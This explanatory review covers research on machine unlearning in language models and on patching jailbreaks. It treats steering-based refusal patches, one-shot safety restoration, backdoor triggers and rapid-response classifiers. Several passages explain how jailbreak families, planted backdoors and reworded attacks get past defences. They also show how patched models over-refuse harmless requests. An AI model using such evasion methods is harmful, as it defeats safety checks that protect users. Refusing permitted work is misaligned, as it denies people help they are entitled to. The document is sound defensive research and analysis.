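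In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) use the worst case over paraphrases for facts that the model should forget and the average for facts that it should keep. They present the worst case as a change from Singh and colleagues' *Unlearning That Lasts*, which they say took the average, but the current version of that paper also takes the worst case. They report forget quality, which is one minus the remaining rate for the worst-case score. The remaining rate divides by the unedited model's score, which matters here because extra wordings raise that score too.

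### Earlier results under the stricter test

RWKU is a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people. Singh and colleagues used several methods to remove facts about ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They used the language-model judge to score the model's answers to RWKU's own questions, then added nine rewordings of each question and the extra context.

Gradient ascent, also used on image generators, reverses ordinary training. GradDiff adds ordinary training on facts that the model should keep. NPO trains the model to avoid the old answers, but limits how strongly it does so. DPO trains the model to prefer a different response. The remaining rates below are calculated from the published scores.

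| Method | Correct, original questions | Correct, worst case | Remaining rate, original questions | Remaining rate, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 78.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 68.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| DPO | 28.2% | 42.0% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 22.1% | 0.00 | 0.28 |

GradDiff appeared to remove the facts completely when tested on the original questions, but more than a quarter of the worst-case score remained. Enough ordinary rewordings also recovered more than RWKU's own adversarial questions, which the model answered correctly 12.7% of the time after GradDiff.

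Singh and colleagues conclude that the earlier tests considerably overestimated unlearning. That is clearly true of GradDiff and NPO, but less so of DPO. On fill-in-the-blank questions, DPO's score rose from 31.9% to 48.2% under the stricter test, but the unedited model's score also rose, from 58.4% to 91.0%. The ratio of DPO's score to the unedited model's therefore barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.53.

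The paper's own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to the target questions. Its worst-case remaining rate was 0.08 on questions and 0.18 on fill-in-the-blank items. With the same settings but 20 people to forget instead of 10, the rates rose to 0.20 and 0.22.

### When exact recall disappears but the fact remains

Yüce and colleagues found an even larger gap on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then unlearns some of them. Extraction strength, a common measure, is how much of the original answer the model can complete word for word. On a small Llama model, a method called FUNDIAL cut extraction strength from 0.706 to 0.047, and the team's own method, ATWU, cut it to a similar 0.035. On reworded questions, however, the worst-case remaining rate was 0.59 for FUNDIAL and 0.16 for ATWU.

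ATWU focuses unlearning on the words that express the fact. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the model needs to unlearn only the name, and training against "full" or "is" would damage its ability to use ordinary language. A small scorer learns which words the model can unlearn without harming the facts it should keep.

The next table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU and for Phi-3 Mini on ten people in RWKU. "Lost" is the relative fall in correct answers about facts the model should have kept.

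| Method | TOFU remaining rate | TOFU lost | RWKU remaining rate | RWKU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.60 | 17.3% | 0.18 | 36.7% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 5.0% | 0.52 | 39.1% |
| DPO | 0.41 | 15.0% | 0.88 | 17.0% |
| RMU | 0.13 | 1.3% | not tested | not tested |
| ATWU | 0.05 | 3.5% | 0.19 | 22.7% |
| JensUn | 0.02 | 9.6% | 0.15 | 36.1% |

The methods rank differently on the two benchmarks. GradDiff had the highest remaining rate on TOFU and one of the lowest on RWKU, and DPO did far worse on RWKU. The two teams also measured different remaining rates for DPO on RWKU, 0.53 and 0.88, using the same model. They tuned the methods separately, and Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once.

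JensUn's low rate on TOFU came with worse replies to ordinary requests. When a judge compared these replies with the unedited model's, JensUn won only 11% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Equal quality would give 50%. In Singh and colleagues' tests on historical facts, JensUn scored 48%, so the damage depends on the model, the data or the settings.

### Multi-step questions and a second language

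A question can also reach a fact indirectly, for example by asking which river runs through an author's birthplace instead of where the author was born. *OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) tested such questions on TOFU, along with paraphrases and questions in a second language that asked for an answer in English. Its method, also called OFMU, alternates between a few steps of forgetting and a step that restores the model's other abilities. It also penalises updates that would affect the facts to be forgotten and those other abilities in the same way.

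These are their forget-quality scores for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, where higher is better:

| Method | Paraphrase | Multi-step | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. All six methods scored 0.03 to 0.07 lower on multi-step questions than on paraphrases. The second language lowered the scores by another 0.01 or 0.02, no more than the variation between repeated runs.

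The table has no column for the original questions, so it doesn't show how much forgetting each method lost when the wording changed. The scores also seem to use a different scale from both the paper's main results, some of which are as low as 10⁻²³⁹, and Yüce and colleagues' forget quality. A score of 0.44 therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the facts were forgotten.

For the same reason, the small effect of the second language is only weak evidence that unlearning carries over to other languages. Translation seldom weakened erasures in image generators either, but in another language model, unlearning in English failed for questions in Hindi script. Singh and colleagues tested their historical facts only in English and name other languages as a possible gap.

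### Naming a face and confirming a name

Paraphrasing was a mild test of unlearning in models that process both images and text. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a three-billion-parameter Qwen model forget the faces of three celebrities and keep those of seven others. They asked the model to name the person in a picture, reworded the question, and then asked whether the picture showed a particular person.

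The unedited model recognised the three people in 77%, 83% and 98% of cases, respectively. The remaining rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Original question | Paraphrase | Yes-or-no question | Kept faces named, original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatImp | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 98.4% |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 40.6% |
| RAZOR | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 40.3% |
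| SLUG | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 21.3% |
| UNDIAL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 2.7% |
| Mmunlearner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 86.9% |
| HFRU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 99.1% |

Of these methods, only SLUG had a clearly higher remaining rate on paraphrases than on the original question. RMU's rate fell, but the forgetting was hardly selective, because the model then named only 4% of the faces it should have remembered.

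After unlearning with RAZOR, the model rarely produced the forgotten names but nearly always confirmed them when a yes-or-no question supplied them. It may still have recognised the faces, or it may just have been inclined to say yes, which counts as recognition in this test.

A hint could also lead a model to name people it had unlearned. For Alex Ferguson, the researchers mentioned a veteran football coach without naming him. Such hints raised recognition of the three faces from 46% to 79% after RMU and from 4% to 33% after SLUG, but recognition stayed below 1% after HFRU.

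HFRU retrains only the part of the model that processes images, and penalises replies that contain keywords for the target. Lin and colleagues argue that this removes the visual association instead of just suppressing the name. Their results support this for HFRU, but RAZOR also edits the image-processing part and failed, so the location of the edit can't fully explain HFRU's success. Several members of the study team also developed HFRU, and the test covers only three forgotten people.

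### Facts that should have survived

A method can pass every paraphrase test by making the model refuse too often. Singh and colleagues checked for this by asking a model edited with JensUn 400 questions about related events, each in ten wordings. The model gave a refusal or a meaningless repetition in 4.2% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for questions about other space missions but 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

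These 400 questions were in the training data that taught the model what to keep, so it might do worse on new ones. On RWKU, where the training and test questions about kept facts were completely different, JensUn's accuracy on those facts fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. The related questions also concern other events, so they don't test whether a model that has unlearned certain facts about the Salem trials can still answer a harmless question about the same trials.

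### The loss function matters more than finding the right words

The clearest comparison of why methods succeed or fail comes from Yüce and colleagues. They gave two versions of unlearning the correct labels for which words carried the facts, and changed only the loss. With plain gradient ascent, the worst-case remaining rate was 0.53. With a loss that limits how far training pushes each word, it was 0.10. If p is the probability of a word from the old answer, that loss is:

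loss = p^β × log p

Plain gradient ascent uses log p alone, which falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the probability of words that are already unlikely and damage the model. The new loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.2, for instance, training stops lowering the probability once it reaches about 0.7%.

JensUn also limits the push, but towards a refusal. If q is the probability of the next word of "No idea", the size of the push on the model's output scores is:

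ordinary loss: 2(1 − q)

JensUn: q(1 − q) × log((1 + q) ÷ q)

At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. JensUn therefore starts gently, which gives the part of the loss that protects other facts time to take effect. On the historical facts, the ordinary loss reduced the worst-case score to 1% and JensUn to zero, so both worked on paraphrases. They differed in the quality of the model's other replies, where the ordinary loss scored 36% against the unedited model and JensUn scored 48%.

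Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, found that a gentle start can prevent forgetting in masked diffusion language models, which write by filling in blanks in any order. An earlier method, MDU, trains such a model to make the predictions it would have made without seeing the question. In one example, the model's answer about an author's birthplace was garbled but still contained "Seoul, South Korea".

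They identify two causes. First, some words of the old answer remain visible when the software calculates the prediction without the question, which can reveal the rest. Second, training stalls on words that the model has memorised. Suppose the next word can only be "Seoul" or "Busan", the model gives "Seoul" a probability of 99.9%, and the training target is 50% for each. MDU's push on the score for "Seoul" is about 0.007. Swapping the two distributions in the loss raises the push to 0.499.

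Garber and Tirer's method, EMDU, makes this swap and hides the whole answer during the first calculation. They report that it forgets at least as well as MDU on TOFU and RWKU and preserves more. The edited model usually returns an empty answer to questions about forgotten facts, which can't leak anything however the user words the question. But Garber and Tirer cite work showing that whether unlearning holds also depends on the length of the answer and the number of denoising steps, which a paraphrase test doesn't vary.

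Even a low worst-case score doesn't prove that the facts are gone. After Singh and colleagues used GradDiff to unlearn a set of historical facts, their model's score was only 2%. Training it on 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions raised the score to 51%. With JensUn, the same training raised the score from zero to 3%.

### Training on paraphrases

An obvious remedy is to include paraphrases in the unlearning data. Singh and colleagues compared ten rounds of training on each question and five paraphrases of it with 60 rounds on the question alone, which is the same amount of training. They tested both versions on other paraphrases.

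| Method | Worst case, original only | Worst case, with paraphrases | Kept facts, original only | Kept facts, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 19% | 12% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

Paraphrases didn't consistently improve forgetting. Only RMU seems to have improved with them, but a higher learning rate probably explains this, because RMU also reached 12% at that rate without paraphrases.

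The largest change was in how much NPO preserved. With paraphrases, the model answered 44.8% of the questions about kept facts correctly, compared with 14.1% without them and 60.1% before unlearning. But the researchers had also paraphrased the questions about facts to keep and didn't test the two sets of paraphrases separately, so the improvement may have come from paraphrasing those questions.

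## PatchBench and the repair of single jailbreak failures

An unlearned model should stop giving certain facts. For dangerous requests, developers usually want the model to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, and a developer who learns of one can try to patch the model against it.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of patch around failures they first confirmed in each model. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and vague requests, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. The WildGuard classifier flagged 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model ranked these by how harmful they were, then the team read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 of them. The resulting 400 failures concern weapons (38.5%), computer attacks (36.0%) and other crimes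 and abuse (25.5%).

### The neighbours and the two scores

The language model Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbours for each failure. The examples below use a harmless request, "Give me three ways to make a sponge cake at home", in place of the harmful one.

| Kind of neighbour | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 10 | "How could I bake a sponge cake in my own kitchen? List three methods." | refuse |
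| Translation (French, Spanish) | 2 | "Dime tres formas de hacer un bizcocho en casa" | refuse |
| Changed punctuation | 3 | "Give me three ways to make a sponge cake, at home!!" | refuse |
| Inverted case | 1 | "gIVE ME THREE WAYS TO MAKE A SPONGE CAKE AT HOME" | refuse |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 3 | "Give me three way to make a spunge cake at home" | refuse |
| Harmless, same form | 5 | "Give me three ways to make a paper aeroplane at home" | answer |
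| Harmless, same words | 5 | "When did sponge cake become popular?" | answer |

Two scores describe the result for each failure:

harmful-neighbour correction score (HNCS) = refusals of the original and its 19 harmful variants ÷ 20

benign-neighbour preservation score (BNPS) = harmless neighbours that the model doesn't refuse ÷ 10

Canesse and colleagues report each score as a percentage, averaged over a model's 50 failures. HNCS corresponds to coverage, except that it includes the target and credits a patch for refusals that the unedited model already made. BNPS corresponds to preservation, but it only checks for refusals, so an answer that has become wrong or incoherent still counts as preserved.

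The scores give repairs credit for many refusals that the models made before editing. The four unedited models in the main test refused between 18.2% and 40.1% of the harmful set. If Qwen, the model with the highest figure, still answered all 50 originals, it refused about 42% of their variants (40.1 × 20 ÷ 19), so many of these jailbreaks depended on their exact wording.

### How activation steering makes a model refuse

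All four patches intervene on the model's internal activations, using a method called activation steering. It needs a refusal vector r, a direction in the activations that goes with refusing. One way to find r is to average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average for harmful prompts that it answers. In its simplest form, the software adds this vector to the activation h in several layers:

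new h = h + α × r

A larger α makes refusal more likely. The four methods differ in how they decide when to push, and how hard.

**AST** (Activation Steering) adds the same vector for every prompt. Canesse and colleagues include it as a control because they expected it to block too much.

**CAST** (Conditional Activation Steering) adds the vector only when a prompt looks harmful. To decide this, it measures how closely the activation aligns with a second vector, which represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. CAST therefore has an explicit threshold, as GRACE does, but it uses the same one for all harmful prompts. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), which introduced CAST, warns that the method is highly sensitive to such settings.

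**AlphaSteer** (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with Δh, the product of a learned matrix Δ and the activation h. It learns Δ so that Δh is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and every harmless prompt in the sample lies along the first. The matrix must then give the first coordinate no weight. If it turns a typical harmful activation, (0.6, 0.8), into the full refusal vector, it adds nothing to a harmless prompt at (0.9, 0). But it adds half the vector to a harmless prompt unlike those in the sample, at (0.9, 0.4), because that prompt's second coordinate is half the harmful prompt's. In a real model, harmless prompts vary in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if harmless prompts did not use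 them.

**AdaSteer** uses two vectors. One pushes towards refusal, and the other counteracts it for prompts that seem harmless. AdaSteer recalculates the strength of each vector for every prompt, as a linear function of the activation's position along a particular direction.

### Results on four models

The table gives HNCS, then BNPS.

| Model | No patch | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
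| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

AST overblocked most on Gemma. It raised refusals of harmful prompts to 87.1%, but the model also refused about 358 of the 500 harmless neighbours. Its two scores averaged 57.8, slightly below the unedited model's 58.5. AdaSteer did as well on Gemma's harmful prompts and preserved 86.7% of the harmless ones, so blocking that many harmful prompts didn't require blocking most of their harmless neighbours.

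AlphaSteer on Qwen came closest to a precise repair, at 92.5 and 94.2. If every response other than a refusal counts as unwanted output, its remaining rate was 0.13 (7.5 ÷ 59.9). The method's remaining rate was 0.40 on Mistral and 0.42 on Gemma. On Llama it was 0.18, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work as well on another.

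Canesse and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. The next table shows the change in BNPS and in MMLU accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Model | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −4.4 / −4.88 | −14.2 / −2.50 | −31.8 / −20.81 | −16.2 / −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.4 / −10.29 | −3.2 / −11.85 | −36.0 / −21.62 | −7.8 / −1.16 |
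| Llama 8B | −23.3 / −2.50 | −31.8 / −5.81 | −49.3 / −6.20 | −26.3 / −0.07 |
| Gemma 4B | −4.0 / −10.20 | −12.1 / −4.00 | −70.4 / −17.20 | −22.0 / −0.52 |

With CAST on Llama, the general knowledge score (MMLU) fell by only 0.07 points, while the preservation score (BNPS) fell by 26.3. A developer who relied on MMLU would have concluded that the patch did no damage. Canesse and colleagues emphasise this case, but they also report the opposite. On Mistral, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer lowered BNPS by little more than 3 points and MMLU by more than 10. A worse answer lowers MMLU but leaves BNPS unchanged, so a tester needs both scores.

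The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer scored 79.7 for HNCS and 74.8 for BNPS, while AST scored 62.5 and 94.5. AST had overblocked most on the small models but was among the methods that overblocked least on this one. Each method has a strength setting, and the tables show only one setting per model, so they don't prove that one method is always more precise than another.

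### Overblocking by words and by sentence form

A patched model may refuse a harmless prompt because it shares a word with the harmful request or has the same form. In the cake example, the model would be overblocking by words if it refused to discuss the history of sponge cake, and by form if it refused to explain paper aeroplanes.

AST overblocked because of both form and words on several models. Nearly all of AlphaSteer's overblocking on Llama came from form. CAST's overblocking came more from form on Llama and more from words on Gemma, so the type of overblocking depends on the model as well as the method.

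This may explain why AlphaSteer looked much safer in its developers' own tests. Sheng and colleagues used the harmless questions in XSTest, a collection for detecting exaggerated caution. Many of these questions contain alarming words. The same Llama model answered 92.4% of them before the edit and 91.2% after it, compared with 4.0% when the refusal vector was always on. XSTest has no questions matched to the form of particular jailbreaks, so it could easily miss the kind of overblocking that *PatchBench* found. But Canesse and colleagues also refitted AlphaSteer with their own data and settings, which could explain some of the gap.

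Results for CAST differ even more. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems with all three models, including the same Llama. They attribute this to its rules misclassifying mathematics as harmful requests. Canesse and colleagues, who chose the threshold from 1,001 values between 0 and 1, found almost no loss on MMLU. The tests are different, but a badly chosen threshold is a likely reason for the zeros.

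### Are these repairs of single failures?

None of the four patches was built from a single failure. For each method, Canesse and colleagues made one patch per model and tested it around all 50 of that model's failures. These are the data they used:

| Method | Data for the patch |
|---|---|
| AST | 100 harmless prompts, combined with 100 pairs of refusing and complying endings |
| CAST | the same, plus 1,500 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts |
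| AlphaSteer, AdaSteer | 300 harmful prompts that the model answered and 1,200 that it refused, plus general harmless prompts |

The settings were then tuned on separate failures and neighbours of the same kinds as those in the test. The scores therefore show how making a model generally more likely to refuse affects its responses to prompts near known failures. They don't show how far a repair learned from one failure would extend. A developer with a single bug report would also need the general data to make any of these patches.

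The study labels the neighbours by kind but doesn't report separate results for paraphrases, translations and misspellings. A patched model that refused every harmful prompt except the two translations would still score 90 for HNCS. Of the 16 scores for patched models in the main table, 14 are below 90, so those models could have failed completely in French and Spanish. Eight of the 20 harmful prompts are the original or versions of it with small changes to punctuation, case, spelling or grammar, so a patched model that refused only those would score 40.

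Some paraphrases are also closer to the original than they might seem. When a harmful prompt included multiple-choice options, Mistral Large was instructed to reword the question but leave the options unchanged.

### The neighbour generator and the refusal classifier

To check whether the scores depended on Mistral Large, Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second set of neighbours. On both scores, averaged over the four models, the methods ranked in the same order as before, but results on individual models changed more. AlphaSteer's HNCS on Mistral 7B rose from 73.2 to 82.6, which put it ahead of AdaSteer, and CAST's BNPS on Llama fell from 70.8 to 60.6. A gap of a few points between two methods on one model is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Both generators also followed the same instructions, so the check doesn't cover kinds of neighbour that the instructions left out.

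The WildGuard classifier identified which responses were refusals. Three people labelled 202 responses, and the classifier's labels matched the majority label on 92.6% of them. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly classified four of the other 124 as refusals. Missed refusals make coverage look worse than it is and preservation look better.

Canesse and colleagues argue that this bias is the same for every method and so can't affect the ranking, but their own results cast doubt on that. If WildGuard missed 14% of refusals everywhere, even a model that refused every harmful prompt would score only about 86, yet nine of the 16 patched scores are higher. The miss rate probably varies with how a model phrases its refusals. That variation could change the order of methods with similar scores, but is far too small to explain AST's results on Gemma.

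### Restoring refusals with one example

A single training example can have a very broad effect on a model that has recently lost its refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which made them comply with nearly any request. They then trained each model for ten rounds on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a short refusal. The table shows the attack success rate on a separate set of harmful prompts.

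| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The final rates were almost the same with 1,000 harmful examples as with 100. Which refusal was used mattered more. One damaged Llama 2 model had an attack success rate of 95.2%, and three refusals of very general requests reduced it to between 0.0% and 0.3%. A refusal to write malware reduced it to 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice reduced it to 15.2%. Even these narrower examples blocked most harmful requests on unrelated topics.

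To explain this, Zhang and colleagues compared the main directions of the gradient from one general refusal with those from their full set of 256 refusals. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means the directions coincide. Training on one refusal therefore moves the weights in much the same direction as training on all 256.

The repaired models seemed to keep nearly all of their performance, but Zhang and colleagues tested this only on general benchmarks and on the tasks that some models had been trained for. For example, a Llama 2 model trained to write database queries scored 45.78% on MMLU before the repair and 45.76% after it. As CAST showed on Llama, a model's MMLU score can stay the same even when the model refuses many close harmless neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model began to refuse harmless requests if they applied the safety direction too strongly.

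### Old refusals or new ones?

The single example probably reactivated refusals that the model had already learned. If it had taught refusal from scratch, we would have no particular reason to expect each model to return to roughly its own starting level. Llama went back to almost no harmful answers, while Mistral returned to 69% of its original rate (16.4 ÷ 23.6) and Qwen to 83%.

Similarly, in unlearning research, training on unrelated questions brought back facts a model had seemed to forget. In both cases, a little training restored something that earlier training had only suppressed. Zhang and colleagues started only from models that already had safety training. A more direct test would use the same single refusal to train a model that had never had safety training.

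The failures in *PatchBench* come from models that nobody had deliberately damaged, so they resemble the 16.4% that remained in Mistral more than the 82 percentage points that the single refusal removed. The one-shot result is therefore no reason to expect that one example would repair them.

A backdoor is another kind of failure that one refusal may not fix. An attacker plants it by adding training examples that make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced attack success with the trigger from 92.7% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B. But *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on the same model with other backdoors, and attack success stayed between 83% and 98% in 19 of 20 settings and was 43% in the other.

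Gao and colleagues planted their backdoors with thousands of examples, far more than Zhang and colleagues used. They also trained the model to keep refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so further training on ordinary refusals had little left to correct. In another of their experiments, which supports this explanation, training on 150 harmful prompts without the trigger, paired with refusals, left attack success between 88% and 96%.

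Their own method, Patcher, does start from one reported failure. It measures how strongly the probability of the harmful response depends on each word or word fragment in the prompt, and treats the most influential ones as the trigger. It then inserts the trigger into the 150 harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse these prompts too, while keeping its responses to 150 harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Attack success fell to 5% or less in all 20 settings.

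Patcher uses the reported failure to work out what to look for, but the repair is broad because of the other 300 prompts. In most of the tests the trigger was "Current year: 2026", and during the repair this phrase appeared only in requests that the model had to refuse. A harmless question containing the phrase would therefore be a hard test of preservation.

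## Blocking a family of jailbreaks after one example

Like Patcher, the method in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) starts from a reported failure. A language model writes similar attacks modelled on it, and the developer builds a defence from them. Peng and colleagues point out that people had broken even some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of their release. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family after seeing an example, instead of trying to build a perfect defence.

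### Turning one attack into a thousand

Peng and colleagues chose six published families of jailbreak. These include attacks that encode the request, hide it inside another task, or build up to it over a conversation. In the hardest setting, the defence gets one successful attack from each family. A language model summarises how that attack works, then writes a new attack in the same style with a different harmful goal. It makes 1,000 attempts per family.

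In a harmless example, the observed prompt might ask for a sponge cake recipe written as a poem, and the generated prompt for a poem that explains how to fold a paper aeroplane. The two prompts share a form but make different requests, so they aren't paraphrases of each other.

The researchers tested each defence on new attacks of the same kind, then on an unseen variant of each family. A variant might use a different code or hide the request in a different task. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with the classifier Llama Guard 2 checking its prompts.

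| Defence | How it uses the attacks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | trains Llama Guard 2 further on the attacks and as many harmless prompts |
| Regular expressions | a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and a filter blocks any prompt that fits one |
| Embedding classifier | a simple classifier learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts |
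| Similar examples | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt |
| Added reminder | the software adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt |

The fine-tuned classifier worked best. With one example per family, it cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same kind of attack and 93.6% on the unseen variants:

remaining rate for the same kind of attack = 1 − 0.996 = 0.004

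remaining rate for unseen variants = 1 − 0.936 = 0.064

The remaining rate was therefore 16 times as high for the variants, though still low. These are averages, so one family may have succeeded much more often than the others.

The classifier also had far more to learn from than a single reported jailbreak. It trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks from all six families and the same number of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 2 could also already recognise many harmful requests.

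### Why regular expressions missed the variants

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For example, "make.*cake" matches any text that contains "make", then any characters, then "cake". It would block "make a sponge cake" and "make a lemon cake", but not "bake a sponge". It would also block "make time for a walk and buy a cake".

With one example per family, regular expressions reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack more than 15-fold. Regular expressions and the embedding classifier both did much worse on the variants, while the two defences built on Llama Guard 2 lost less of their effect.

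This is probably because many of the variants change the characters that a pattern has to match. A pattern that recognises one code won't match another, whereas a trained classifier can also use the prompt's meaning and its general resemblance to an attack. The way Peng and colleagues generated the patterns probably also made them narrow. The language model had up to five tries to write a pattern that matched one attack and none of a set of harmless prompts, so a pattern that fitted only that attack was good enough. Peng and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

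### How much the generated attacks helped

To measure the effect of the generated attacks, Peng and colleagues also trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples. Attack success, averaged over both tests, was 12% with the copies and about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per family. Generated attacks roughly halved attack success against regular expressions and the embedding classifier, but made little difference to the added reminder. The fine-tuned classifier also improved when a more capable model wrote the attacks, by about 40% between the weakest model and the strongest.

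In Singh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on paraphrases didn't consistently help models forget facts. Generated attacks may help more because they combine the same form with many different requests, which can teach a classifier to treat the form itself as a warning sign. But the classifier could then also block harmless prompts with the same form.

Some of the generated attacks were not really attacks. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the language model was supposed to write a dangerous request, but it wrote a request for instructions on making a device that warns a community of an emergency. If such a prompt is labelled as an attack in the training data, the classifier learns to block something harmless.

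Later work suggests that this matters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that many of the attacks they generated produced answers that didn't address the original harmful question. Training on these attacks made the classifiers worse, so the team kept only attacks whose answers contained enough of the harmful information. Three of the five *Rapid Response* researchers, including Peng, also worked on this study.

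### The limits of the two tests

Peng and colleagues designed the unseen variants themselves, so the 93.6% depends on how much they chose to change. Some changes were modest, such as using more of the same kind of example or adding an instruction. Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it works, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it. An average over variants also understates the risk from an attacker who needs only one variant to work, as the worst-case scores for unlearned facts showed.

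Peng and colleagues measured overblocking on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences increased refusals by a margin the researchers consider acceptable, and the fine-tuned classifier increased them only minimally. But the researchers had trained that classifier on harmless prompts from WildChat and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

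Ordinary conversations are also an easy test, because few of them resemble an attack. Suppose one harmless prompt in 10,000 has the same form as a jailbreak, and the classifier blocks every such prompt. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, although preservation for those prompts is zero. Testing on close harmless neighbours like those in *PatchBench* would reveal the problem.

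However well it works, rapid response starts only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues say it suits cases where each failure does little harm and the developer notices the failure quickly. It may be inadequate if one answer could cause a disaster.

### Real jailbreaks over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier on jailbreaks that other people had written. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for those that worked. To imitate daily use, the researchers drew ten samples for each day, favouring templates that were popular or gaining votes, and added a different harmful request to each sample.

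A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week on new prompts, using the classifier's own labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with human labels did no better.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only if jailbreaks change gradually, so that each week's classifier still detects most of the next week's attacks. If a new kind of jailbreak appears, the classifier may label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

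Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten known harmful questions in turn, each about a different kind of harm. If a model's answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, but caught some computer-generated attacks that the classifier had missed. It depends less on wording than the classifier does, but it needs a harmful answer before it can start.

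The real miss rate is probably higher than 5.5%. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't adapt to it. Most of the samples also reuse one of the 76 templates, and attacks have changed a lot since 2023.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, build their defence before a jailbreak appears. They write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics, and have a language model generate prompts and answers for both. They then vary these examples with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, and use them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the answer as the model writes it.

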